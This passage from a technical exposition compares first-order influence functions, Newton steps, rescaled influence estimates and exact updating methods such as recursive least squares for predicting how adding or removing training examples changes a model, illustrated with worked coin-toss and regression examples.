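With 200 added values, the estimate is 20, which is impossible because a mean can't exceed the largest data point. The true mean approaches 10 as more values are added but never reaches it, while the estimate keeps rising by 0.1 per value. Removing all 50 of the +10s leaves only −10s, so the true mean is −10, twice as far from 0 as the estimate. Removing 50 values therefore changes the true mean three times as much as adding 50, although the estimated changes are equal and opposite.

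The overshoot has a simple cause. The gradient of each new value is its distance from the *old* mean, which is 10. As the mean rises towards the new values, each of them pulls less, but the first-order estimate keeps every pull at its starting strength. When the +10s leave, the mean moves away from them and there are fewer observations left to hold it in place. The estimate still divides by 100, although only 50 numbers remain. (Groups of unlike examples don't reduce to a single weight in this way, so their errors also depend on how similar the examples are.)

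### Adding an example and taking it out again

Adding an example exactly and then removing it exactly returns the model to where it started. The same is not true if the removal is a first-order estimate computed at the updated model. After the exact addition, the residual has shrunk by a factor of 1 + h, and so has the inverse Hessian times x. The removal estimate is therefore

−H⁻¹xe/(1 + h)²

The addition moved the parameters by H⁻¹xe/(1 + h), so the first-order removal recovers only 1/(1 + h) of the shift. In the example with 100 numbers, adding 100 values of +10 moves the mean from 0 to 5. The first-order removal then estimates a fall of 100 × (10 − 5)/200 = 2.5, which leaves the mean at 2.5 instead of 0. With 200 added values, the mean rises to 6.67 and the first-order removal brings it back only to 4.44.

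The fraction left behind is h/(1 + h), which is the leverage of the example once it is in the data. In machine unlearning, this means that if someone's record has a leverage of 0.3, using an influence function to delete it from a linear regression leaves 30% of its effect on the parameters.

A test that computes both estimates from the original model would not reveal any of this, because they are equal and opposite and so cancel whether or not either is accurate.

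### When parameters are nearly as numerous as examples

Without a penalty, the leverages of the n old examples add up to the number of parameters, d, so their average is d/n. With ten parameters and a thousand examples, the average is 0.01, and the first-order estimate is usually good enough for both adding and removing an example.

With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average leverage of a training example is 0.5. If the inputs are independent Gaussian variables, a new example from the same distribution has an average leverage of d/(n − d − 1), which is about 1. Removal estimates are therefore about half the true shift, and addition estimates are about double it.

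| Parameters (n = 1,000) | Average leverage, old example | Average leverage, new example | Removal estimate ÷ truth | Addition estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 900 | 0.90 | 9.09 | 0.10 | 10.09 |

The last two columns are for an example of average leverage. With 500 parameters, the leverage of individual new examples stays fairly close to that average, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. For squared loss with n and d both large, Cui finds a corresponding factor of 1/(1 + V)² in the squared shift from an example, where V is in effect the leverage of an example outside the data. With a negligible penalty and n = 2d, V is 1, so the true shift is half the first-order estimate for an addition.

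In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) use the removal factor to explain why influence estimates are usually too small but still rank groups of examples well, a question Koh, Ang and colleagues had left open. If most examples have about the same leverage, the estimates are all too small by about the same factor, so their order doesn't change. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested logistic regression, where a similar factor holds approximately. Across image, text and audio datasets, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples typically had a larger effect than the influence functions predicted. On film reviews with 512 inputs each, the estimates got worse as they reduced the number of examples towards the number of inputs. A stronger penalty made the estimates more accurate, because it adds curvature that remains after examples are removed and so lowers their leverage.

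When the task was to tell cats from dogs, the relationship between the estimated and actual effects depended on how the removed groups had been chosen, and the estimates did not even rank the groups correctly.

Ranking candidates by estimated effect is probably less reliable for additions than for removals, since new examples need not resemble the training data. In the case with 500 parameters, a new example with inputs three times as large as usual has a leverage of about 9, and its estimated effect is ten times too large. Suppose candidate A has an estimated effect of 2 and a leverage of 4, while candidate B has an estimated effect of 1 and a leverage of 0.25. Their true effects are 0.4 and 0.8, so a developer who relies on the estimates will pick the wrong candidate. High leverage tends to produce a large estimate, so the candidates with the largest estimates are often the ones whose effects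 are most overestimated.

### Recursive least squares

Recursive least squares uses the exact formula to update a regression as data arrive. Gauss worked out the method in the nineteenth century, and it went largely unnoticed until Plackett rediscovered it in 1950. It stores the parameters θ̂ and the inverse Hessian V. For each new example, it

1. computes the leverage, h = xᵀVx;
2. replaces V with V − VxxᵀV/(1 + h);
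3. computes the residual e = y − xᵀθ̂ from the old parameters;
4. adds Vxe to θ̂, using the new V.

To remove an example, it replaces V with V + VxxᵀV/(1 − h) and then subtracts Vxe from the estimate, using the new V. With the observations 2, 4 and 9, V starts at 1/3 and the estimate at 5. Adding a second 9 changes V to 1/4 and raises the estimate by 1/4 × 4, to 6. Removing that 9 changes V back to 1/3 and lowers the estimate by 1/3 × 3, to 5.

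Each update takes on the order of d² operations, no matter how many examples came before. With d = 500 parameters, that is about 250,000 operations, compared with about 375 million for refitting to 1,000 examples. Adding an example doesn't require the old data, and removing one requires only that example.

*Regularization-Induced Bias and Consistency in Recursive Least Squares* (2021) states as a theorem that after every update, the parameters are exactly those that a fit to all the data so far would give. The inverse of the starting V acts as a penalty whose total weight stays fixed. The procedure would fail if the penalty grew with the data, because each new example would then add curvature in every direction and the change to H would no longer be rank-one.

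Some applications constantly add and remove examples. *RLS Framework with Segmentation of the Forgetting Profile and Low Rank Updates* (2025) describes a regression on a moving window, in which new samples enter and old ones leave at each time step. The updates are mathematically exact, but computers round the results. Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye (2026), in *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)*, explain that each rank-one correction can subtract nearly parallel quantities, so rounding errors can build up until V is no longer a valid inverse Hessian. Removing an example with a leverage close to 1 is especially sensitive to rounding because it requires dividing by a number close to zero.

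To fix this, they store a triangular factor of the data matrix instead of V and update it with rotations, which keep the rounding errors bounded. When there are more parameters than examples in the window, this also reduces the computation per update from the order of d² operations to the order of Nd, where N is the number of examples in the window.

### Support vector machines

The incremental and decremental support vector machine of Cauwenberghs and Poggio does the same for a classifier with a different loss. It adds an example by raising that example's coefficient from zero in steps, and removes one by reversing the procedure. To choose the steps, it divides the training examples according to where they lie relative to the margin, a band on each side of the boundary between the classes. The three groups are the examples on the edge of the margin, those on the wrong side of that edge and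 those beyond it on the correct side.

As long as no example changes group, the coefficients of the examples on the margin change linearly with the new example's coefficient. The algorithm can therefore calculate how far to raise the new coefficient before the first example changes group. It raises the coefficient by that amount, moves that example to its new group, and updates a stored inverse matrix with a formula much like Sherman–Morrison. It repeats this until the new example reaches the margin or its coefficient reaches the maximum allowed, which takes a finite number of steps.

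The exact path consists of straight segments joined at the points where examples change group. An earlier approximation by Opper and Winther extends the first segment all the way, as an influence function would. Cauwenberghs and Poggio report that this gives satisfactory results for leave-one-out testing in most but not all cases. The approximation fails when enough examples change group to bend the path.

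Adding or removing an example safely beyond the margin requires no computation because it does not change the solution (Okumura, Suzuki and Takeuchi, 2018, *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification*). The limiting factor is usually the size of the stored matrix, which grows with the square of the number of examples on the margin. Cauwenberghs and Poggio tested the method on datasets of up to several thousand examples.

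### Why exact updating stops here

Both methods depend on a quadratic objective. In least squares, an example's curvature is xxᵀ at any parameter values, so a single d × d matrix stores all the curvature information an update needs from the old examples. The support vector machine has a quadratic objective with linear constraints, so its solution path is straight until an example changes group. Cauwenberghs and Poggio say their procedure extends to other models of that form, including support vector regression.

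Logistic regression falls outside this class because the curvature of each example depends on the predicted probability, so it changes for all the old examples as soon as the parameters move. No fixed matrix can summarise them, so an exact update has to use the original data again. According to Okumura and colleagues, incremental methods need at least one pass through the whole training set, apart from special cases. A Newton step gets close to the retrained model for such losses, but it isn't exact.

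Okumura and colleagues bound the answer instead of estimating it. For regularised linear classifiers, they use only the old parameters and the added or removed examples to calculate an interval that is guaranteed to contain the retrained model's score on a test example. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the predicted class is certain without retraining. In an artificial dataset of 1,000 examples with five inputs, the intervals determined the class of eight out of ten test examples after ten training examples were changed. The intervals get wider as the penalty gets weaker, so they are least useful where leverage is highest.

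The exact formulas still apply to some nonlinear models. Wu, Dobriban and Davidson (2020), in *DeltaGrad*, point out that rank-one updates also work for a linear model whose inputs are features from a pretrained network. Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye do something similar with random sine-like features, which let a linear regression fit curved relationships. In both cases the update is exact only for the final linear layer. If retraining on the new data would also have changed the features, the formula omits that part of the effect.

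## Newton steps and other corrections for curvature

In linear regression, dividing the first-order estimate by 1 + h gives the exact effect of adding one example. Correcting the estimate for a group of different examples requires a matrix instead of the single number h. In most other models, the curvature also changes as the parameters change. The Newton step uses the full matrix but treats the curvature as fixed throughout the step.

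### One step with the new Hessian

Newton's method fits a quadratic to the loss at the current parameters, matching its slope and curvature, and moves to the quadratic's minimum. To estimate the effect of changing the data, we take one such step from the trained parameters θ̂, using the loss for the changed dataset.

Let H again be the Hessian of the summed loss. Let g_A and H_A be the summed gradients and Hessians of the added examples at θ̂, and g_R and H_R those of the removed examples. The old gradients sum to zero at θ̂, so the new total loss has gradient g_A there after an addition and −g_R after a removal. The Newton steps are

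adding: θ̂ − (H + H_A)⁻¹ g_A

removing: θ̂ + (H − H_R)⁻¹ g_R

The first-order estimates for adding and removing data use the same gradients as the Newton steps, but both use H⁻¹. If the loss is quadratic, the fitted quadratic is the loss itself, so one Newton step gives the exact answer for a group of any size. For other losses, the Newton step is wrong only because the curvature changes between θ̂ and the new minimum.

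When a group of examples is added, using the old Hessian can get the sign of the effect wrong as well as its size. Suppose a linear regression has two parameters and its old Hessian is the identity matrix. A developer adds ten examples with inputs (1, 0) and a residual of 1 each, and one example with inputs (0, 1) and a residual of 4. The first-order estimate shifts the parameters by (10, 4). The new examples add curvature of 10 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so the exact shift is (10/11, 4/2), or about (0.91, 2). If the target function is the first parameter minus the second, the first-order estimate is a rise of 6, but retraining gives a fall of about 1.09.

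Pregibon noticed in 1981 that the Newton step is very accurate for leaving single examples out of a logistic regression. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) uses the step to estimate the effect of both dropping and adding pairwise comparisons in leaderboards. The leaderboards are ranked with a Bradley–Terry model, a form of logistic regression in which each comparison is one example. Dropping a comparison changes the Hessian from H to H − H_n, and adding one changes it to H + H_n. Because H_n has rank one, the Sherman–Morrison identity reduces both steps to a rescaling by leverage. Reversing the result of a comparison needs no correction, because in logistic regression the curvature is the same for both outcomes.

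### Why addition is safer for the inverse

If every loss is convex, H_A has no negative curvature in any direction. H + H_A is then at least as curved as H in every direction, so if H has an inverse, H + H_A has one too, and the smallest curvature can't fall. (The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, can still rise if the new examples add curvature only where there was already plenty. Conjugate gradients may then need more iterations.)

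Removing data reduces curvature, sometimes to zero. For example, removing the patient with a unique disease leaves H − H_R with zero curvature for the disease coefficient, so the matrix has no inverse. If a little curvature remains, the inverse exists but can be very large, and small errors in the gradient then produce large errors in the step. A penalty prevents this by keeping the curvature at or above λ.

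Koh and colleagues derived limits for removing identical copies of one example from a regularised model's training data, when the target function is linear in the parameters. The Newton estimate is between 1 and 1 + σ/λ times the first-order estimate, where σ is the largest curvature of the training loss without the penalty. The upper limit is not very informative because σ is usually far larger than λ. For adding copies, the same algebra gives a factor between 0 and 1. For k copies of an example with leverage h, the factor is 1/(1 + kh) for addition and 1/(1 − kh) for removal.

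None of this is guaranteed for neural networks, where an added example can have negative curvature. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) addresses this problem for full conformal prediction, which gives a range of plausible answers for a test input by refitting the model with that input and each label it might have. The paper starts from the Newton step for one added example and replaces the Hessians with Gauss–Newton matrices, which leave out the part of a network's curvature that can be negative. For squared error, the matrix contributed by the added example depends on its input but not its label, so the same updated inverse can be used for every label.

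### One hundred coin tosses

A one-parameter logistic model shows which errors the Newton step corrects and which remain. The model predicts heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so θ is the log-odds of heads. Fitting it to 100 coin tosses with 50 heads gives θ̂ = 0. After k more heads are added, the exact estimate is ln((50 + k)/50).

At θ = 0, the loss on a head has gradient 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Every toss, heads or tails, has curvature 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the old Hessian is 25. For k added heads, the first-order estimate is 0.5k/25 = 0.02k and the Newton step is 0.5k/(25 + 0.25k). The same formulas apply to removals, with a negative k.

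| Change to the data | Exact log-odds | First-order estimate | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 heads | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Add 50 heads | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Add 200 heads | 1.61 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| Remove 10 heads | −0.22 | −0.20 | −0.22 |
| Remove 40 heads | −1.61 | −0.80 | −1.33 |
| Remove 50 heads | −∞ | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Adding 200 heads makes the odds five to one for heads, and removing 40 makes them five to one against, so the true shifts are the same size. The first-order estimate is about two and a half times the true shift for the addition and about half of it for the removal. The Newton step has an error of the same size in both directions. With a heads and b tails after the change, it simplifies to 2(a − b)/(a + b), which depends only on the final proportion of heads.

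Under this expression, the Newton step also can never exceed 2, although the true log-odds keep rising as we add more heads. The curvature of each toss falls as θ moves away from zero, from 0.25 at θ = 0 to 0.14 at θ = 1.61. The real loss is therefore flatter than the fitted quadratic, and its minimum is further away. Removing all 50 heads makes the exact answer infinite, but the Newton step is −2. The remaining Hessian is 12.5, so the calculation gives no sign of the problem.

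A second Newton step, which recomputes the gradient and Hessian at the new parameters, removes most of the error. With 200 added heads, it moves the estimate from 1.33 to 1.59. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that repeating the step often reaches the retrained model when the loss is convex.

It doesn't always do so, even for coins. Suppose that 90 of the original 100 tosses were heads, so θ̂ = ln 9 = 2.20, and that 80 tails are added. The exact log-odds are then 0. Each toss has a curvature of only 0.09 at θ̂, so the Newton step goes to −2.25, about twice as far as it should, while the first-order estimate goes to −5.80. A second Newton step lands at 2.43, further from the answer than the original model, and the steps keep growing. Solvers usually guard against this by shortening any step that fails to lower the loss. The added tails raised the Hessian at θ̂ from 9 to 16.2, but a larger Hessian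 there doesn't make the quadratic accurate far from θ̂.

### A new inverse for every group

The first-order estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, and the same inverse Hessian works for every group. The Newton step has neither advantage, because H + H_A depends on the group.

This matters most when a developer has to choose the group. To choose 10 examples from 1,000 candidates with the first-order estimate, the developer scores each candidate separately and takes the best 10. A Newton score for a group isn't the sum of individual scores, so this shortcut no longer finds the best group. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups, too many to score individually.

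When the group of examples is already known, the computation is more manageable because the Woodbury identity extends Sherman–Morrison to several examples at once. If each of k examples contributes a rank-one matrix and H⁻¹ is already in memory, the only matrix left to invert is k × k. With 2,048 parameters and 10 new examples, this reduces the work from roughly 8.6 billion operations to 42 million.

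### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins proposed rescaled influence functions in 2025 to get much of the Newton step's accuracy while keeping a sum. They compute the Newton step for removing each example alone and add the results:

removing: θ̂ + the sum of (H − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ over the removed examples

For logistic regression and similar models, each term is the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. The leverage hᵢ is now pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, where pᵢ is the model's predicted probability, because an example's curvature depends on that probability. The estimate accounts for the curvature lost by removing each example, but each term is computed as if all the other removed examples were still in the training set.

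Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this rescaling on removals from five datasets, with 512 to 3,294 inputs and 1,600 to 9,600 examples each. For each dataset and each way of choosing groups, they made 40 groups of increasing size. Some groups were random, some were clusters of similar examples, and others came from the examples with the most extreme estimated influence. They compared the estimates with the results of retraining for predicted probabilities, test loss and loss on the original training set. The rescaled estimates were close to the retrained results in nearly every case and usually agreed with the full Newton step. They were accurate even on the cat and dog images, where ordinary influence functions had put the groups in the wrong order. They were less accurate on the audio data and some subsamples of the film reviews.

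They also tested data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. They gave a test image the wrong label, such as "truck" for a car, added it to the training data and trained a model. They then estimated how removing the image would change the model's score for it. Ordinary influence functions tended to underestimate the effect, which could make a planted example look less important than it was. The rescaled estimates were much closer. Comparing models with and without the image could also have tested estimates of the effect of adding it, but they computed only the removal estimates.

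They define the method only for removal, so the addition version here is a derivation, not a published result. The Newton step for adding example i alone is −(H + Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ. If Hᵢ has rank one and gᵢ lies in the same direction, as in logistic regression, Sherman–Morrison gives

adding: θ̂ − the sum of H⁻¹gᵢ/(1 + hᵢ) over the added examples

The leaderboard paper supports this formula for one added comparison, but not the practice of summing it over a group.

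The coin example shows why the sum can fail. Each toss has a leverage of 0.25/25 = 0.01, so the rescaled estimate for k added heads is 0.02k/1.01. This gives 0.99 for 50 heads and 3.96 for 200, hardly better than the first-order estimates of 1.00 and 4.00. For 40 removed heads, it gives −0.81 instead of −0.80. When 200 heads are added, each head's term includes its own curvature of 0.25 but leaves out the curvature of the other 199.

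The assumption that fails is what Rubinstein and Hopkins call cross-sample incoherence. It requires the overlap between any two examples' curvatures, measured relative to H, to be at most δ, which they expect to be small. For Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, δ is roughly √d/n, up to logarithmic factors, while the leverage is about d/n. When d = 400, an example's leverage is therefore about 20 times its overlap with any other example. But if two examples are identical, their overlap is as large as their leverage.

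The coins satisfy the assumption with δ = 0.01, but the theorem then gives only a weak guarantee. It covers the removal of at most 49 tosses. For 40 removed heads, it allows the rescaled estimate to differ from the Newton step by up to 1.06, which is more than the estimate itself, while the actual difference is 0.53. A one-parameter model is an especially hard case because all curvature lies in the same direction and even a head and a tail overlap completely.

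### Rescaling for the size of the group

In their 2026 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins multiply the rescaled estimate by a second factor, n/(n − k), when removing k of n examples. A random group has roughly the same mix of curvature as the full dataset, so removing it shrinks the Hessian by a fraction of about k/n in every direction. They removed random groups from a synthetic dataset of 65,536 examples and from the film reviews. The doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were both much closer to retraining than the other estimates, especially for large groups.

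The extra factor also brings the estimate in the coin example close to the Newton step. For 40 removed heads, the scaled estimate is −0.81 × 100/60 = −1.35, compared with a Newton step of −1.33. The corresponding factor for addition, also derived here, is n/(n + k). The scaled estimates are 0.66 for 50 added heads and 1.32 for 200, compared with Newton steps of 0.67 and 1.33.

This works because a new toss has the same curvature as an old one. New data often don't resemble the old data so closely. The regression discussed earlier has a feature that is zero throughout the training data and a total penalty of 0.1. Suppose the training set has 1,000 examples, and the developer adds ten copies of the example with a value of 1 for that feature.

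| Method | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | 100 |
| Rescaled | 9.09 |
| Doubly rescaled | 9.00 |
| Newton step (exact here) | 0.99 |

The 1,000 old examples contain no information about this feature, but the second factor corrects for the ten new ones as if they increased curvature by 1%. Rescaling each example separately removes most of the error. The remaining error comes from the overlap among the ten copies, which only the full Newton step includes.

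### Expanding the parameters' response

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) corrects for curvature by keeping the second-order term in the expansion of the parameters. This makes the estimated parameters a quadratic function of the group's weight, rather than a linear one as in an ordinary influence function. The method also raises the weight of the other examples as it reduces the weight of the removed group, to keep the total weight constant.

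Let G be the group's average gradient multiplied by the inverse of the dataset's average Hessian. Let B be the group's average Hessian multiplied by that same inverse. Their estimate of the shift is then equivalent to

−tG − t²(I − B)G, with t = −k/(n − k) for removal

where I is the identity matrix. (Theorem 1 in the paper adds its two terms in a way that corresponds to increasing the group's weight, but a later formula, used to select groups, has the correct signs for removal.) They treat only removal. The same derivation for addition gives the same expression with t = k/(n + k).

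The correction depends on how the group's curvature differs from the dataset's. If the two are the same, B is the identity and the squared term vanishes, leaving exactly the Newton step. The curvatures are the same for the coins, so the estimates are 0.67 and 1.33 for the additions and −1.33 for removing 40 heads. The gain over the ordinary influence function comes entirely from keeping the total weight fixed, which for removal gives the same factor of n/(n − k) that Rubinstein and Hopkins use.

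If the new examples have much more curvature than the old data in some direction, the correction can be far worse than no correction. For a single example with leverage h in a large dataset, it replaces 1/(1 + h) with 1 − h. Adding one example with the previously unused feature, whose leverage is 10, gives a first-order estimate of 10, a corrected estimate of about −90 and a true coefficient of 0.91. For removal, the correction replaces 1/(1 − h) with 1 + h. Leverage is at most 1 for an example already in the data, so the correction can be too small but has the right sign. The correction is therefore riskier for additions than for removals, although the Newton step it approximates is safer for additions.

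Basu and colleagues also omit the third derivative of the loss, which measures how curvature changes with the parameters. This derivative is zero for the balanced coin at θ̂ = 0 but nonzero for the coin with 90 heads.

The correction was tested with logistic regression on synthetic data and handwritten digits, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the examples. It improved the correlation between predicted effects and retraining results most for large groups and for groups from a single class. On the digits, the improvement was almost always above 40% when more than 36% of the examples were removed. Pearson correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects were the right size, however. For a small neural network, the estimates with and without the correction were both too small, and neither correlated meaningfully with retraining.

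Basu and colleagues also used the second-order estimate to search for the most influential group, which is harder than ranking single examples because the squared term depends on pairs of examples. The groups they found had higher influence than groups chosen by first-order ranking, but they measured that influence with the same second-order estimate and did not check it by retraining.

### Expanding the target function

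Heo and colleagues leave the first-order parameter shift alone and keep the curvature of the target function instead. Write uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ for each example, u for the sum over the group and H_f for the Hessian of the target f. Their estimates are

removing: f changes by about ∇fᵀu + ½uᵀH_f u

adding: f changes by about −∇fᵀu + ½uᵀH_f u

As in the earlier example with the mean, only the linear term changes sign between adding and removing data. If the target is a convex loss, the quadratic term is never negative, because a convex curve never lies below its tangent. The quadratic term therefore reduces the predicted benefit of a helpful change and increases the predicted damage of a harmful one.

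Multiplying out the quadratic term gives a sum of uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ over all pairs in the group, including each example paired with itself. A pair makes a positive contribution when the two examples push the target in similar ways. For binary logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the contribution of examples a and b is

(pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) × the similarity of their inputs

where y is the label, either 0 or 1, and the similarity is measured through H⁻¹H_f H⁻¹. Two examples with similar inputs and the same label have errors of the same sign, so adding both helps less than the sum of their separate effects. Two examples with similar inputs and different labels have errors of opposite signs, and adding both helps more than the sum, since together they mark where the boundary between the classes should be.

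The interaction term does not include the curvature that new examples add to the training loss. If the target is the coin's log-odds, H_f is zero, so the estimate for 200 added heads is still 4.00. Heo and colleagues introduce their method with the example of near-duplicates, where adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. Part of this redundancy arises because each further copy moves the parameters less, and their formula leaves that part out.

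A curved target shows how the two kinds of error combine. Suppose the target is the average loss on held-out tosses, 75% of which are heads. At θ̂ = 0, this loss is 0.693, its gradient is −0.25, and its curvature is 0.25.

| Estimated change in held-out loss | Add 50 heads | Add 200 heads |
|---|---|---|
| First-order shift, linear target | −0.250 | −1.000 |
| First-order shift, curved target (Heo and colleagues) | −0.125 | +1.000 |
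| Newton step, linear target | −0.167 | −0.333 |
| Newton step, curved target | −0.111 | −0.111 |
| Retraining | −0.114 | −0.108 |

For 50 heads, including the target's curvature corrects most of the error. For 200 heads, the first-order shift is three times the Newton step, so the quadratic term is nine times as large as it should be. Adding this term changes the prediction from a fall of 1.000, which is impossible because it would make the loss negative, to a rise of 1.000, although the new data actually reduce the loss. The target's curvature is most useful once the parameter shift is about the right size.

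Heo and colleagues don't correct the shift as Basu and colleagues do, because in a non-convex model the trained parameters may not vary smoothly with the weights of the examples, while the loss on held-out data is still a smooth function of the parameters. In their tests, adding Basu and colleagues' term to their own made little difference or made the estimates worse. Their objection is to expanding the response in powers of the weight, and it doesn't apply to a Newton step with a convex loss.

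### What each correction costs

The computation needed depends on whether the developer is evaluating one group or comparing many candidates. In this table, a solve means computing the product of an inverse Hessian and a vector, for instance with conjugate gradients.

| Method | Prepared once for a target | Further work for each group |
|---|---|---|
| First-order estimate | One solve | Add up the scores |
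| Rescaled | One solve, plus a leverage for every candidate | Add up the scores |
| Heo and colleagues | A solve and a product with H_f for every candidate | Add up the shifts and take dot products |
| Basu and colleagues | One solve | One solve with H and a product with the group's Hessian |
| Newton step | Nothing | One solve with H + H_A or H − H_R |

Rescaling adds little computation if H⁻¹ is already in memory, and Rubinstein and Hopkins found the extra running time negligible in their experiments. Without a stored inverse, computing the leverages requires solving a separate linear system for each candidate, whereas the first-order estimate requires solving only one, for the target. The extra computation could be a serious obstacle for large models.

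Heo and colleagues reduce the computation their method needs by approximating the Hessian and projecting gradients into a much smaller space. For a pool of about 270,000 training texts and a language model with 8 billion parameters, preparing the gradients took 22 GPU-hours, a step that first-order selection also needs. Choosing the examples then took 0.07 GPU-hours per target. Their procedure adds one example at a time and penalises candidates that resemble those already chosen. This avoids comparing every possible group, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

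Basu and colleagues compute their correction with a second conjugate-gradient solve. Their method took 28.2 seconds on average on the digits, compared with 16.7 for the first-order estimate. A Newton step for the same group needs only one solve, using the Hessian of the changed dataset. If the loss is convex and the developer already knows which examples to add, there is little reason to use their correction, since the Newton step needs no more solves and does not reverse the sign of the estimate when leverage is high.

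## How the error grows as more examples are added

A first-order estimate for a batch of new examples leaves out the curvature that each example adds, the overlap between the examples' curvatures, and the change in every example's curvature as the parameters move. The rescaled estimate includes each example's own curvature, the Newton step adds the overlap, and retraining adds the changing curvature. The difference between each result and the next therefore measures the effect of one omission.

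When 50 heads are added to 100 balanced coin tosses, retraining gives log-odds of 0.69. The first-order estimate is 1.00, the rescaled estimate is 0.99 and the Newton step gives 0.67. Overlap accounts for 0.32 of the first-order error and each toss's own curvature for only 0.01, while the changing curvature offsets 0.03. These proportions depend on the data. A single example with high leverage has nothing to overlap with, so its own curvature matters most.

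### The 1 + k/n rule

Suppose the loss is quadratic and the k new examples have the same average curvature as the n old ones. Their summed Hessian is then H_A = (k/n)H, and the exact shift is

−(H + H_A)⁻¹g_A = −H⁻¹g_A/(1 + k/n)

The first-order estimate, −H⁻¹g_A, is 1 + k/n times the actual change, so it is too large. When k such examples are removed, the same algebra gives a factor of 1 − k/n, so the estimate is too small.

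| k/n | Estimate ÷ true shift, adding | Estimate ÷ true shift, removing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | no data left |
| 4 | 5 | impossible |

The rule requires similar curvature but not similar gradients. In linear regression, curvature depends only on the inputs, so the new examples can have any labels.

The error as a share of the true shift grows in proportion to k. If the new examples all shift the result in the same direction, the total shift also grows roughly in proportion to k at first, so the absolute error grows roughly with k². In the dataset of 100 numbers with mean 0, adding 10 values of +10 gives an error of 0.09 and adding 20 gives an error of 0.33, almost four times as much.

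The rule fails for small batches when the model has many parameters, because ten examples cannot add curvature evenly in 100 directions. For random Gaussian inputs and residuals, the estimate overshoots by a factor of about 1 + (k + d)/n, where k is the number of new examples, d the number of parameters and n the number of old examples, with k and d both small compared with n. The d/n term comes from each new example's own leverage, and the k/n term from its overlap with the other new examples. With 10,000 old examples, 500 parameters and 100 new examples, the overshoot is about 6% rather than 1%.

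Keeping more terms of the Taylor series doesn't help with large additions. The series for 1/(1 + k/n) converges only when k is less than n. When 200 values of +10 are added to the 100 numbers, the true mean is 6.67, but the first-, second- and third-order estimates are 20, −20 and 60. Removing typical examples doesn't cause this problem, because k can't exceed n.

### Random and worst-case groups

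For losses that are not quadratic, the sharpest results are in the 2026 paper by Rubinstein and Hopkins, and they concern removal. Earlier proofs assumed that the loss's curvature stays above some positive minimum at every parameter value. Logistic regression without a penalty violates this assumption, because its curvature approaches zero as the parameters grow. Adding a penalty restores it, but the resulting bounds are very weak. With a penalty of typical strength, Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that the older bound on the Newton step's error grows like k²n/d². For n = 1,000,000 examples, d = 100 parameters and k = 25 removals, that is 62,500, while the best parameter vector has a length of about 1.

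Their general theorem needs only local conditions. The Hessian of the loss on the remaining data must change little along the Newton step, which keeps the gradient small at the end of the step. The loss must also have enough curvature near that endpoint, so that a small gradient means a minimum is close.

To find out how the errors scale, they apply the theorem to logistic regression without a penalty. They assume independent standard Gaussian inputs, a best parameter vector of moderate length, and values of k and d much smaller than √n. The labels need not come from a logistic model. Up to constants and powers of log n, they prove the following rates as both upper and lower bounds:

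| Distance | Random group | Worst-case group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | kd/n² | (k² + kd)/n² |
| First-order estimate to Newton step | (k + d)√(kd)/n² | (k² + d√(kd))/n² |

Removing a random group moves the parameters by about √(kd)/n. Dividing the bottom-left entry by this shift gives (k + d)/n, the same relative error as in the quadratic case. The Newton step's error comes only from the change in curvature and is about the square of the shift. The curvature changes roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and the effect of a given change on the step is also roughly proportional to that distance.

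With n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 25, the shift is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. The two estimates differ by 125 × 50/10¹², or about 6 × 10⁻⁹, which is roughly 0.01% of the shift. The Newton step's error is about 0.005% of the shift. So the theorem proves that the Newton step is better in a setting where the first-order estimate is already good enough for almost any purpose. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random groups still hold when k and d are fixed fractions of n. If so, removing 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples for a model with 500 parameters would make the two estimates differ by around 15% of the shift, which would matter in practice.

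A worst-case group consists of examples chosen to push in the same direction. Once the group has more members than the model has parameters, both distances grow like k²/n², and the theorem no longer shows any advantage for the Newton step. For much larger worst-case groups, the Newton step is conjectured to have an additional error of k²d^(3/2)/n³, which arises when the removed examples all line up with one remaining example.

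Their results for rescaled estimates separate the effect of overlap between examples from the effect of each example's own curvature. For random groups, rescaling each example removes the part of the gap proportional to d√(kd), which comes from the examples' own leverage. The part proportional to k√(kd) remains until the second factor, n/(n − k), corrects for group size.

The general theorem applies to additions almost unchanged, because its proof uses the gradient and Hessian of the changed loss and doesn't assume that examples were removed. Adding examples with convex losses makes the curvature condition easier to meet, but it can also make the Hessian change faster along the step. The upper bounds for random groups should also apply if the new examples come from the same Gaussian distribution, because the summed gradient of k new examples is of the same order as that of k old ones. The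 matching lower bounds for additions remain unproved. The worst-case rates for removal have no counterpart for additions, because they depend on the group coming from the n existing examples, and an added example can be arbitrarily extreme.

### Bounds for arbitrary weights

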